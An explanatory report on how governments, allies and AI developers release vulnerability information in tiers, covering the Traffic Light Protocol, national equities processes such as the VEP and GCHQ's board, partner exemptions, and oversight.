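# Tiered Release of Vulnerability Information Among Allies, AI Developers and Governments

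## What tiered release means and who takes part

Tiered release means telling different groups different things about a security flaw, at different times and with different limits on how they may use the information. Software companies, national cyber agencies and alliances all do some version of it, because publishing full details of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, while silence leaves everyone who runs the product exposed without knowing it. The U.S. Government acknowledges, in its charter for handling the flaws its agencies know about, that the choice between disclosing and withholding a flaw "is not always a binary determination". Its other options include sending protective advice to certain organisations without disclosing the flaw, informing American and allied government bodies at a classified level, and alerting the manufacturer indirectly.

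### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or an AI system that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines the term more broadly, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. This includes bad configurations and unexpected interactions between two sound systems, as well as programming errors. The guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988.

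An exploit is working code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. Some exploits do no more than prove that the flaw is real, and security researchers call these proofs of concept. A patch is an update that removes the flaw, and the vendor, meaning the organisation that makes or maintains the product, normally writes it. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the vendor has no fix because it does not yet know of the flaw. (People use the word loosely, and CERT/CC avoids it for that reason.)

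A flaw can stay dangerous long after the vendor has fixed it, because a patch protects only those who install it. CERT/CC distinguishes the product, like a make and model of car, from the instance, like one particular car on the road. After the vendor fixes the product, each owner has to fix their own instances, which for embedded devices may mean installing new firmware or replacing the unit.

Information about a vulnerability can help both defenders and attackers. Defenders want to know which product and which part of it is at fault, and under what conditions, so they can find exposed machines, switch off the weak function or write a rule that detects intruders. The same details show attackers where to look. Even a patch can help them, since anyone can compare the new version with the old one. CERT/CC aims to balance defenders' ability to act against attackers' advantage, and warns that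 a public notice without a remedy can tip that balance towards attackers. Withholding information can also cause harm. *Time to talk*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), attributes the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya attacks to a government withholding severe vulnerabilities and then losing its own exploits.

### The four settings of a tier

CERT/CC summarizes the disclosure process as a question that everyone who knows of a vulnerability keeps asking: who else needs to know what, and when? The process ends when nobody else needs to know anything. In CERT/CC's experience, disputes over disclosure are mostly about when to report, how much detail to include and whom to tell.

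Tiered release sets who receives the information, what they receive, and when. Release between governments must also set how recipients may use it. A tier is a group of recipients who get the same content at the same time, under the same limits on use. Two agencies that receive the same document on the same morning are in different tiers if one may use it only to repair its own networks and the other may also use it to search for intruders abroad.

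Permitted use covers both acting on the information and passing it on. CERT/CC's *Public Awareness*, a chapter of the same guide, advises discussing with every party beforehand what it may disclose further, and expecting some negotiation. Between states, a harder question is whether the recipient may use the flaw to break into someone else's systems, and if the holder doesn't address this, the recipient is left to decide.

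### Levels of content

Content comes in five levels, from least to most sensitive for a government that holds a flaw:

1. that a flaw exists in a given product;
2. how to reduce the risk, for instance by switching off a function or blocking some kind of traffic;
3. technical detail, such as where the flaw lies and what triggers it;
4. a working exploit;
5. how the holder came to know of the flaw, and who found it.

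In civilian practice, the main dividing line comes after the second level. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* uses the term "limited disclosure" for telling users enough to protect themselves while withholding technical details and proof-of-concept code. This is meant to slow down anyone building an exploit until a fix is released and in use. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, typically including exploit code. Supporters argue that customers can then press the vendor to act and other researchers can check the claim, which they may not be able to do with fewer details.

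Tiered release needs a minimum level of detail as well as a maximum. Disclosure is meant to prompt action, and CERT/CC points out that it fails if the recipient gets too little detail to act on. A holder who trims every message to the safest level may keep the vulnerability secret without getting any machines fixed.

The fifth level is unusual because knowing how an agency learned of a router flaw does not help an attacker get into the router, but it may expose an informant or an interception method that took years to build. American intelligence agencies protect such details with tearlines. *ICD 209 Tearline Production and Dissemination* (2012), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), defines a tearline as a portion of a report that gives its substance without identifying sensitive sources or methods. For independent researchers the ranking is reversed, because who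 found the flaw is the detail they most want published.

A level does not have to include the ones below it. For example, the American charter gives the option of spreading protective advice without disclosing the vulnerability, which amounts to level two without level one.

### One flaw, five audiences

Take an invented case. A national cyber agency learns, from a source inside a foreign hacking group, of a flaw in the remote-management function of a router. The manufacturer has sold the router to households, ministries and electricity companies in thirty countries, and nobody has attacked it yet. The agency might set its tiers like this:

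| Recipient | Content | When | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Technical detail and a proof of concept; nothing about the source | Day 0 | Build and test a patch |
| Close ally's cyber agency | Technical detail, signs of intrusion to look for, a general account of the source | Day 2 | Search and protect its own government networks; no passing on, no offensive use |
| Wider alliance | That a serious flaw exists in this model, and which function to switch off | Day 20 | Protect alliance and defence-ministry networks |
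| Infrastructure operators | An instruction to switch off the function, with no mention of a flaw | Day 30 | Change their own equipment; brief contractors who must do the work |
| Public | The patch and a brief description of the flaw | Day 45 | Any |

The vendor gets the proof of concept because its engineers have to reproduce the fault before they can fix it. The close ally does not get one, since it only needs to recognise an attack. Unlike the vendor, though, it is told roughly where the information came from, which helps it judge how urgent the threat is. Tiers therefore do not have to follow a single ranking of trust, and a scheme that assumes they do will give some recipients material they have no use for.

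The row for the operators is the weakest. An engineer at a power company who receives an unexplained order to disable remote management on four hundred routers has good reason to delay, and CERT/CC observes that defenders often avoid even patching unless they are given sufficient justification. A careful reader can also tell from the order which function contains the flaw. Withholding the explanation preserves some secrecy but makes operators less likely to comply, and that is not obviously a good trade.

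The public notice needs its brief description for a similar reason. CERT/CC advises against silent fixes, where a vendor repairs a flaw without mentioning it in the release notes, because far fewer people install them. The day numbers in the table are illustrative. The order of notice and the length of the embargo (the agreed period of silence) are separate questions.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

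Civilian organisations most often mark such messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, or TLP. Britain's National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Center created it in 1999, according to SecurityWeek. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of the teams that deal with cyber attacks, now maintains the standard and issued version 2.0 in August 2022. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* sets out four labels, one of which has a stricter variant:

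- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only. At a meeting, that means the people in the room. It suits a warning to one official and is of little use for handing a flaw to a company that must put ten engineers on it.
- TLP:AMBER lets recipients share within their organisation and with its clients, on a need-to-know basis, so that those people can protect themselves.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT removes the clients and keeps the information inside the organisation. In the router case this is the natural label for the vendor.
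- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a community, though never through publicly accessible channels. If the sender does not define the community, it means the cybersecurity and defence community at large.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. It replaced the older TLP:WHITE.

A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows has to get explicit permission from the source.

How widely an AMBER warning can be shared depends on who counts as a client. "Clients" ordinarily means those who receive cybersecurity services from the organisation, but for a team with national responsibility FIRST extends the word to stakeholders and constituents. An agency that sends an AMBER warning to an ally's national team may therefore have approved its release to much of that country's government. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from CISA, the American civilian cyber agency, defines the word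 more narrowly, as only constituents that have a legal agreement with CISA. The guide also tells agency staff who pass AMBER material to constituents to re-mark it AMBER+STRICT, since otherwise each recipient could share it with its own clients.

Outsourcing can also cause problems. Under CISA's reading, an organisation that outsources its cybersecurity may not share AMBER information with its provider without the originator's permission. An electricity company in the router example could therefore receive a warning that it lacks the staff to act on and may not pass to its contractor. The sender can prevent this by adding a caveat, a line that names the further recipients it will accept.

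TLP specifies who receives the information and how far they may pass it on, which covers one of a tier's four settings and part of another. It has no label for the date a restriction ends or for what a recipient may do with the content, and FIRST did not design it for rules on storage or encryption. Senders can fill some of these gaps with caveats. One of CISA's examples forbids a security provider to use the information on behalf of its other clients.

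TLP is also a convention without legal force. CISA states that it does not override legal obligations and is not intended to affect freedom-of-information laws. The same note mentions the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which required federal agencies to share certain threat data with one another, whatever colour the sender had chosen. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) commits the American government to following the markings on information that companies and individuals volunteer, "when not in conflict with existing law or policy". The government has a reason to keep this commitment, because it would lose future tips by breaking it. A sender who needs legally binding protection has to rely on a contract or formal classification.

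### The parties and what they want

CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* distinguishes the finder, who identifies the flaw, from the reporter, who tells the vendor, though one person often does both. Finders want the flaw fixed. Many also want credit or a reward, and assurance that nobody will sue them over their research. Vendors want enough time and detail to write a patch, and as little bad press as possible.

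An AI developer is the vendor of a model and often runs it as an online service too. In *Vulnerability Disclosure*, a study for the European think tank interface, Herpig (2024) calls such a party a code-and-system owner, because it can fix a flaw on its own machines without waiting for customers to install anything. The most important AI flaw here is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Because a jailbreak is often just text, a precise description of one may already be a working exploit.

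AI developers want early warning of jailbreaks that affect their models, but they have reason to hesitate before telling competitors about jailbreaks that work on the developers' own models. In some cases it is hard to identify the vendor. For example, CERT/CC once published a note on a weakness common to all classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, a standard training method. The inventors of gradient descent had no deployed system to repair, and nobody had a list of the developers who had deployed affected classifiers.

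State bodies (government agencies of any kind) now include institutes that test AI models, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. A testing institute has to reproduce a jailbreak to judge how serious it is, so it needs about as much detail as a vendor, although it cannot repair the model.

An ally wants to hear early and in enough detail to act. It also wants to be free to warn its own ministries and companies, which is most likely to conflict with what the holder wants. International norms give the ally only modest support. In 2015 a United Nations expert group agreed that states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information on "available remedies", and the General Assembly later endorsed this. The norm is voluntary, and remedies belong to the second level of content, well below the level of technical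 detail.

The national agency that holds information about the flaw has the most divided interests. Herpig, drawing on OECD work, notes that governments can fill almost every role at once, finding flaws, running vulnerable systems, writing code and coordinating other people's repairs. Their intelligence services may also want a flaw left unfixed so they can use it to enter an adversary's network. Some states settle that conflict through an equities process, which weighs telling the vendor about a vulnerability against keeping it secret for intelligence, police or military use.

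## How a government decides whether to disclose, withhold or tell allies

The United States has published more detailed rules for its equities process than Britain, Canada or Australia. The White House released them on 15 November 2017 as the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Under the charter, agencies should disclose a flaw they find unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

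### The American process, step by step

An agency must submit a vulnerability that is newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw counts as newly discovered if the government learned of it after 16 February 2010, when an earlier version of the process took effect, though agencies may also submit older ones. It counts as publicly known once the vendor knows about it or information about it is public. A vendor can take months to fix a flaw it knows about, and an agency may therefore use the flaw in that time without the board ever seeing it. The process excludes poor configuration, misuse of a device's ordinary features and products designed without security, so it is uncertain whether a jailbreak would qualify.

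The Equities Review Board makes the decision. It meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent, and its members come from ten bodies: the Office of Management and Budget, ODNI, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The FBI attends under Justice. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence, attends under Defense and runs the secretariat that receives submissions. A White House official directs the process.

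A case moves through these steps:

1. The agency that knows of the flaw sends it to the secretariat with a recommendation to disclose or restrict it.
2. Within one business day, the secretariat notifies the other agencies.
3. Any agency that claims an equity, meaning a stake in the decision, has five business days to agree or object.
4. If an agency objects, technical experts from both sides meet within seven business days to look for a consensus. If they fail, they send the board a set of options.
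5. The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't.
6. An agency that disputes the result can contest it through the National Security Council's procedure for disagreements between departments.
7. If the decision is to disclose, the submitting agency informs the vendor, within seven business days where possible.

The board's criteria fall into four groups. The defensive criteria cover how widely the product is used, how likely attackers are to find the flaw and how much damage they could do with it. They also cover whether enough users will install a patch to outweigh the risk of showing attackers where the flaw was. For an old industrial controller that nobody updates, disclosure may leave the owners worse off. The operational criteria cover the flaw's value against important targets, whether the agency has another way in, and whether disclosure would expose a source. The other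 two groups cover the harm to relations with industry and with foreign governments if they learned what the United States had known. The charter does not assign weights to the criteria, so two boards could both follow the rules and reach opposite decisions on the same facts.

The board reassesses each withheld flaw every year until the government discloses it, the public learns of it, or something else removes the risk.

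### The options between disclosure and secrecy

The charter allows protective advice, classified warnings to allies and indirect alerts to the vendor. It also lets the board limit how the American government itself uses the flaw, for example by allowing its use against only one target.

A government can combine these options. In the router case, the board might let one agency use the flaw against the foreign hacking group for six months, tell two allied cyber agencies about it at a classified level, and have American power companies switch off remote management in the meantime. Each part makes the others riskier. The advice to power companies gives a clue to the flaw, and the two allies have to decide what to tell their own power companies.

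Classification makes it harder for allies to protect their exposed routers. Most of the routers belong to firms and households, and a classified warning reaches only cleared officials on secure networks. An ally could protect its defence ministry but be unable to warn hospitals that run the faulty model. The public charter allows the government to tell allies about a flaw but leaves the terms to whoever tells them. It doesn't specify which allies qualify, whether they may use the flaw for their own intelligence operations, or whether they must put it through their own equities process.

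Other governments also use partial measures, mainly to protect themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) both collects foreign intelligence and defends networks. Its *Responsible Release Principles for Cyber Security Vulnerabilities* (2022) commits it to do all it can to protect Australian systems from a flaw it retains, for instance by publishing advice that reduces the risk. Canada's counterpart, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), says it may build a defence and deploy it on government systems and critical infrastructure. A defence installed only on Canadian networks does not protect an ally that runs the same product.

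### Britain, Canada and Australia

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, published its process for deciding whether to disclose vulnerabilities in November 2018. Its defensive side, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has more influence over the process. A technical panel of experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first. An Equity Board, chaired by a senior civil servant who is usually from the NCSC, then decides. An oversight committee under the NCSC's chief executive sits above the board, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects how British authorities use surveillance powers. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* describes the chief executive as the final arbiter, who can refer exceptional cases to the director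 of GCHQ and then to the Foreign Secretary. GCHQ reviews its decisions within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

British reviewers weigh possible remedies, operational necessity and defensive risk, according to the version of the criteria that Tech Monitor reproduced. Under necessity, they ask how heavily GCHQ relies on the flaw and whether disclosure would affect partners. Under defensive risk, they assess the danger to "the UK and its allies", including companies and private citizens. That wording is broader than Australia's or Canada's. ASD's framework has the single objective of keeping Australia and Australians safe, and CSE's factors refer throughout to networks in Canada or of importance to Canadians. Canadian officials might still consider allies, but the published list doesn't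 require it, so an official could follow it to the letter and withhold a flaw that barely affects Canada but badly exposes a NATO partner.

CSE seeks agreement between its defensive and intelligence sides at each level. A technical panel assesses the flaw and advises an Equities Review Board. Two directors general co-chair the board, one from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and one from signals intelligence, and its members include the federal police and the domestic security service. If the board can't reach a consensus, the case goes to the heads of the two sides, and if they can't agree, to the chief of CSE. Both sides report to the chief, so the person who makes the final decision is responsible for intelligence results as well as security.

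Two of the Canadian factors are worth copying. Reviewers ask whether CSE has a comparable capability that would achieve the same result, which forces the intelligence side to defend its need for this particular flaw. They also assess whether the vendor is able and willing to fix it. CSE may postpone a disclosure it has already approved if it judges that release would raise the risk, and it resumes the disclosure once the risk has fallen. That is sensible when a small vendor can't produce a patch, but without a time limit a postponement could last as long as a decision to withhold. CSE reviews decisions to retain at least every twelve months, but the framework sets no equivalent interval for postponed disclosures.

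The Australian process makes disclosure easier to approve than retention. According to ASD's *Responsible release principles*, a group of technical experts assesses the flaw and can release it without senior approval. If the experts recommend keeping it secret, they must consider ways to reduce the risk, and a board of senior managers then reviews the flaw and the proposed protections. ASD may retain a flaw only if the national interest in keeping it "strongly outweighs" the interest in disclosure. ASD also says it will disclose any flaw that a malicious actor is likely to find and exploit, whereas the other three governments treat rediscovery as one factor to weigh. It reviews its retention decisions "on an on-going basis", with no fixed interval.

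### Flaws received from a partner

So far the holder has been free to disclose the flaw if it wishes. A government that learned of the flaw from an ally may have promised not to. The four processes deal with this differently:

| Country | Treatment of a partner's flaw | Who still looks at it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Exempt where an agreement with the partner restricts disclosure | The agency that received it; the board's chair gets a report |
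| Britain | Exempt if it came from the United States, by SecurityWeek's account | Unclear |
| Canada | Inside the process; an ally's earlier review under a similar process counts as a factor | The technical panel and the board |
| Australia | No separate rule in the published principles | Unclear |

The American exemption covers flaws subject to partner agreements and those connected with sensitive operations. The agency records such a flaw internally and reports it directly to the chair of the board. Other members learn only how many exempt flaws each agency holds, and the detailed rules are in a classified annex. If a foreign service gave the NSA a flaw in hospital equipment on condition that the vendor was never told, the Department of Homeland Security would see only that the NSA's total had risen by one, so it couldn't argue for fixing the flaw as it normally would. The full board also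 does not reassess exempt flaws each year, because they never entered the process.

According to SecurityWeek, the American and British governments each exempt flaws shared by the other from being considered for disclosure. The American text is narrower, since the exemption depends on an agreement and the text does not name Britain. The difference may be small in practice if the two agencies attach the same restriction to everything they exchange.

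Some exemption makes sense because few services would share a flaw if the recipient's trade ministry could vote to tell the vendor. The supplier may be protecting an operation or an informant. The usual safeguard is originator control, the rule that a recipient may not pass information on without the supplier's consent. Without this rule, the recipient might never have learned of the flaw and could not have protected even its own ministries.

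A review by the supplier doesn't settle whether the recipient should withhold the flaw. A supplier whose own country barely uses a product can reasonably decide to withhold a flaw in it, while the same product may run half the water utilities in the recipient's country. If the supplier passes the flaw on before finishing its own review, each side can treat the review as the other's responsibility. The exemption also gives an agency that wants to avoid review an incentive to obtain a flaw through a partner. Outsiders can't tell whether any agency has done so, because the counts are secret.

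Canada's approach seems better. CSE assesses flaws it has "otherwise obtained" in the same way as its own discoveries, and an ally's earlier review is one factor in that assessment. The framework doesn't specify how much weight the review gets. A careful recipient would at least assess its own exposure and, if that exposure is serious, ask the supplier to allow disclosure or the release of protective advice. The supplier can still refuse, but it would then know the risk to its ally.

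Australia's principles don't make clear whether ASD's default of releasing vulnerability information covers flaws it learns about from a partner. ASD says it releases the information "when we become aware of them", which would include a partner's tip, but elsewhere it describes the flaws as ones it discovers itself. A partner that wants to know how ASD would treat its tip should get the answer in writing before sharing anything.

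### Continental Europe

Governments in continental Europe have published much less. Dutch law does, however, require police to report any unknown flaw they learn of while hacking a suspect's device, and a prosecutor who wants to delay the report needs an investigating judge's authorisation. The rule doesn't cover the intelligence services, but it involves a judge before the delay begins, unlike the four processes above.

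Elsewhere, a task force at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, recommended in 2018 that EU member states set up "government disclosure decision processes", its name for equities processes. In the same year Herpig published a model for Germany under which the state could keep a flaw secret only temporarily. The German coalition that took office in 2021 promised to go further, by neither buying flaws nor leaving them open, but it broke up in 2024 before making the promise law.

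The lack of published rules matters more to an ally than any particular rule. An ally that shares a flaw has to ask each time which ministry will see it, whether anyone will review it, and whether the recipient's police may use it.

### What the published figures show

American agencies disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to vendors or the public through the VEP in fiscal year 2023, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Twenty-nine were first submissions, and 10 were cases from earlier years that were reconsidered. ODNI lists the number known to have been patched as "unknown".

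The ten reconsidered cases, about a quarter of the total, suggest that the government sometimes reopens an old decision to withhold a flaw and releases it. Nobody outside the government can tell how long the agencies had held those ten flaws, or how many others they reviewed that year and kept secret.

ODNI reported 39 disclosures for 2023 but did not publish the number of vulnerabilities submitted for review, so the public cannot calculate a disclosure rate. Thirty-nine disclosures out of 45 submissions would suggest a strong preference for disclosure, while 39 out of 400 would suggest the reverse. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that the classified version, which goes to Congress, must state how many flaws agencies submitted for review and how many they excluded from it. The classified exclusion figure would give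 some idea of how much the partner exemption and the other exceptions matter.

Before these figures, the best-known number came from the NSA, which stated in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The percentage has a defined base, but that base excludes flaws that skipped the review and flaws in products neither made nor used in the United States. It also doesn't show when the flaws were disclosed, so an agency can use a flaw for three years, disclose it when it is no longer valuable, and still count it.

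An analysis in Lawfare showed how little a single disclosure reveals, using a vulnerability that GCHQ had reported to Microsoft. GCHQ might have found the flaw and reported it straight away, used it until an opponent captured it, or caught someone else using it. The analysis considered all three creditable and called for GCHQ to confirm which was true, since the answer would help people judge the policy. Neither the American count nor any list of vendor acknowledgements distinguishes between these possibilities.

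The count also doesn't measure how severe the flaws were or whether disclosing them protected anyone. An agency that doesn't know whether vendors fixed the 39 flaws it reported has measured only its own output. Patches are usually public, so following up on 39 cases should not take much work.

### The argument over withholding

Officials who defend withholding say it lets them reach targets that they can't reach in other ways. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who led the release of the charter, argued that some flaws help the government act against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", in a post quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). GCHQ names terrorist groups, organised crime and hostile states, and ASD gives the example of intelligence that prevents a terrorist attack.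 On this view, the flaw exists whether or not the agency uses it, and disclosing it gives up a source of intelligence while adversaries keep theirs.

Ian Levy, then technical director of the NCSC, also argued that disclosing a flaw can itself make the product's users less secure, as Tech Monitor reported. This would be true of the industrial controller that nobody updates. Levy called it "naïve" to think that Britain could simply disclose everything, and argued that separating the NCSC from GCHQ wouldn't help, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. The intelligence agencies would go on looking for flaws, and the defenders would be less likely to see them or have a say in what happened to the flaws.

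That is a strong argument for including defenders in the discussions, but a weaker one for giving the same organisation the final say, since a separate defensive agency could have a legal right to attend.

Critics reply that agencies can't secure the vulnerabilities they withhold. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, pointed to exploits stolen from the NSA, the best known being EternalBlue, and called on governments to report vulnerabilities to vendors instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. Nathan Wenzler of the consultancy Moss Adams told SecurityWeek that fixing flaws in software that billions of people use would protect citizens more broadly than keeping those flaws for intelligence work. Others doubt how much agencies need undisclosed flaws. Chris Morales of the security firm Vectra said that tricking a user remains the most successful way into a system, and that attackers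 save zero-days for their most critical needs.

If agencies use zero-days only where nothing else works, they may need few of them, but each may be hard to replace. Ed Williams of Trustwave, another security company, noted that WannaCry spread two months after the vendor had released a patch, and concluded that poor defences were a large part of the problem. He is right about the victims who hadn't patched, but the timing of disclosure still matters, because an earlier patch would have given them longer to install it.

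The critics have a better case on transparency and oversight. SecurityWeek objected that only government agencies take part in the British and American decisions and that neither process had realistic independent oversight. It also doubted that Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) could do much, since the law forbids the commissioner to jeopardise an intelligence operation. That doubt proved too pessimistic, as IPCO visited GCHQ twice in 2019, observed a meeting of the Equity Board and recommended changes. IPCO's role was voluntary until regulations gave it a statutory basis on 8 December 2022, according to its *The Equities Process*. In Australia, an independent inspector-general reviews the decisions and receives an annual report on all of them, which also goes to the defence minister.

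British inspectors found that GCHQ made careful, evidence-based decisions about individual vulnerabilities, but IPCO "queried the extent to which GCHQ is assessing the aggregate risk" of those decisions over time. The aggregate risk can be high even when each individual risk is low. If an agency holds 50 flaws and each has a 5 percent chance of being found by an attacker within a year, each decision can look reasonable. But the chance that attackers find at least one of them that year, assuming the discoveries are independent, is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. A board that reviews cases one at a time will miss this combined risk unless someone calculates it.

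IPCO also wanted more involvement from ministers, including a first annual report from GCHQ to the Foreign Secretary. Sean Sullivan, an adviser at the security company F-Secure, asked for the number of flaws disclosed and the number kept. Agencies might object that totals help adversaries estimate the agencies' capabilities. But an adversary would learn very little from a percentage, or from a total published after several years, and the public could still check whether disclosure is really the default.

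### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The American figures for 2023 became public only because Senator Ron Wyden released them, after he received them in the last days of the Biden administration. Their release set a precedent for later years.

In Canada, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) began a review of CSE's framework in September 2023. NSIRA has access to classified material and may look beyond the framework, according to its *Communications Security Establishment’s Equities Management Framework* (2025), which contains the letters that opened the review. NSIRA published those letters in July 2025 and listed the review as "submitted". A public version of the findings would be the first outside assessment of the Canadian process, including its treatment of flaws from allies.

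British oversight has come under financial pressure. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the Equities Process among the duties the commissioner has taken on without extra money, and records a budget cut of about 4 percent for 2025/26. It warns that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. Inspectors could easily cut the time they spend on the Equities Process, because few people would notice.

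AI may force larger changes. In *After the Flood* (September 2026), Michael Daniel, who oversaw the VEP as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argued that an AI-driven surge in vulnerabilities requires the United States to change how it retains them for offensive operations. The process was built for far fewer cases. Circulating each flaw to ten bodies and allowing five business days for objections is workable for a few dozen flaws a year. With hundreds a month, the board would have to sort them into classes and decide most without discussion, and a default of disclosure would then matter far more than it does now. The case for withholding would also weaken, because adversaries can use similar tools to find the same flaws, so a withheld flaw is likely to stay secret for less time and be less useful.

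Gold (2026) reported in July, in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, that the Trump administration had set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which companies and government engineers check and fix flaws. Gold Eagle speeds up repair of the flaws that reach it, but the equities process still governs which of the government's own discoveries are sent there.

### What a decision record should answer

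A reviewer usually arrives months after the decision and has only the file to go on. The file should let someone who disagrees with the outcome see where they part ways with the people who made it. These questions cover most of what goes wrong in the processes above:

- How did the agency learn of the flaw, and when? If it came from a partner, which term of which agreement restricts disclosure, and has anyone asked the partner to lift it?
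- Did the partner carry out its own review, and did that review consider exposure outside its own country?
- Who runs the product, at home and in allied countries, and how recent is that information?
- How likely is an attacker to find the flaw within the next year, and what is the estimate based on?
- Which operation needs the flaw, and what would the agency use if it lost it tomorrow?
- Why did the board reject protective advice, limits on its own use, or a classified warning to allies? "Not applicable" is a poor answer where allies run the product.
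- Which allies know, what may they do with the information, and who agreed to that?
- Which agencies objected, and did any of them have responsibility for defence?
- How many flaws does the government already withhold in this product or from this vendor, and what is the combined risk?
- When is the next review, and what event would bring it forward?
- If the decision was to disclose, did the vendor release a patch, and who checked?

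## How allies share case by case

In case-by-case release, a government that knows about a flaw decides separately, for each flaw and each ally, whether to share it, which details to give, who may read them and what those readers may do with them. Telling Britain about a flaw in a router does not commit the government to telling Norway later.

### From decision to document

American agencies call this a foreign-disclosure decision. An official with delegated authority must approve it before a foreign government may receive classified American information. The rules distinguish disclosure, in which the ally's officer sees or hears the information, from release, in which the ally gets a copy to keep. The official normally considers whether sharing serves American interests, whether the ally will protect the material about as well as the United States does, and whether less detail would serve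 the same purpose. In the router case, less detail would probably be enough, since a tearline version can leave out the informant.

The official then marks the document. NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", bars release to any ally. A "releasable to" marking allows release to named countries, so REL TO USA, GBR lets cleared British officials read the document if their work requires it. The marking restricts readers by nationality but doesn't restrict how they use the information. A British analyst who protects hospitals and another who breaks into foreign networks can both read the document. A holder that wants only the first to act on it must write that limit into the document or into an agreement that covers it.

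The Washington think tank CSIS (2025) criticised this system for putting security ahead of sharing. It found complex procedures, standards that differ between agencies, and a default to NOFORN even when the information involves no highly sensitive source or method. It also pointed to harsh penalties for individual officers. If officers can lose their careers for releasing too much but risk nothing by withholding, NOFORN is the safer choice for them, whatever the policy on allies.

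Originator control still applies after information is released. If the British agency copies one line about the router into a warning for electricity companies, it must get the American supplier's permission before sending the warning. This may take a day or a month, depending on who handles the request. The supplier can shorten the wait by naming someone who can consent at short notice.

Limits on use need the same care, because many standing agreements cover only defence. *NATO Allies Need to Come to Terms With Offensive Cyber Operations* (Smeets, 2019) describes a memorandum on "Information Assurance and Computer Network Defense" that the American and German defence ministries signed in May 2008. The Pentagon has several such memoranda with allies. An agreement with that title does not obviously permit a recipient to use a flaw for spying or attack. A holder can avoid a dispute by specifying,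 for each release, whether the ally may use the information to repair its own systems, hunt for intruders, collect intelligence, or attack.

The holder also has a legal reason to ask how the information will be used. A state that knowingly helps another state commit an internationally wrongful act can share responsibility for it, and information about a vulnerability can count as help. Lawyers disagree about how much the helper must know. A holder that has written down the permitted uses is in a better position than one that shared the information without specifying any.

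### The duty to report back

The terms of a release should require the ally to tell the supplier when it first uses the flaw, sees any sign that a target has noticed or that someone else is using the flaw, or loses any of the material. The supplier needs these reports for its own decisions. If an ally's laptop goes missing with the router file on it, the supplier may immediately lose its justification for keeping the flaw from the manufacturer.

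Governments do not reliably disclose that they have lost control of a cyber tool. *Five good reasons for NATO's pragmatic approach to offensive cyberspace operations* (Jensen, 2022) cites the CIA, which lost control of some of its tools in 2016. American authorities were still warning American organisations about related flaws in 2019. An ally can hardly expect to be warned sooner than the government's own hospitals and companies unless the agreement sets a deadline, such as 24 hours after a suspected loss.

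The duty is also hard to enforce. The supplier cannot see inside the recipient's agency, and a recipient that has broken the terms has the least reason to report it. Its main incentive to report is that the supplier may withhold the next release if it learns of the breach some other way. That incentive is weak for an ally that expects to receive little anyway.

### Why intelligence agencies share more readily

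Max Smeets, who studies cyber conflict at ETH Zürich, explains why armed forces hesitate to share exploits in *Why NATO Countries Don’t Share Cyber Weapons*, published by The National Interest. An exploit costs almost nothing to copy, but it is a rivalrous good, meaning that one party's use leaves less for the others. Selling fighter jets to an ally doesn't make a government's own fleet less effective, but a government that shares an exploit may lose it when the ally uses it, because the target can discover the flaw and close it.

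The size of that risk depends on the operation. Spies try to go unnoticed, but a military cyber command often aims to disrupt or destroy something, and visible damage brings in investigators. Suppose, for illustration, that each spying operation has an independent 2 percent chance of exposing the flaw, and the holder plans ten of them. The chance that the flaw stays secret through all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. If an ally adds ten spying operations of its own, that chance falls to 67 percent. If the ally instead carries out a single attack with a 50 percent chance of exposure, it falls to 41 percent.

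Intelligence agencies also need to avoid interfering with each other's operations. Two allies that plant separate spying programs on the same machine double the traces there, and an investigator who finds one program may find the other. *King of the hill* (Guerrero-Saade, 2020) describes how allied services go through a bureaucratic process to avoid working on the same victim, while hostile groups build malware that detects and removes rivals' malware, much as antivirus software does. The allied process requires each service to reveal something about its targets, which makes sharing a tool as well a smaller step.

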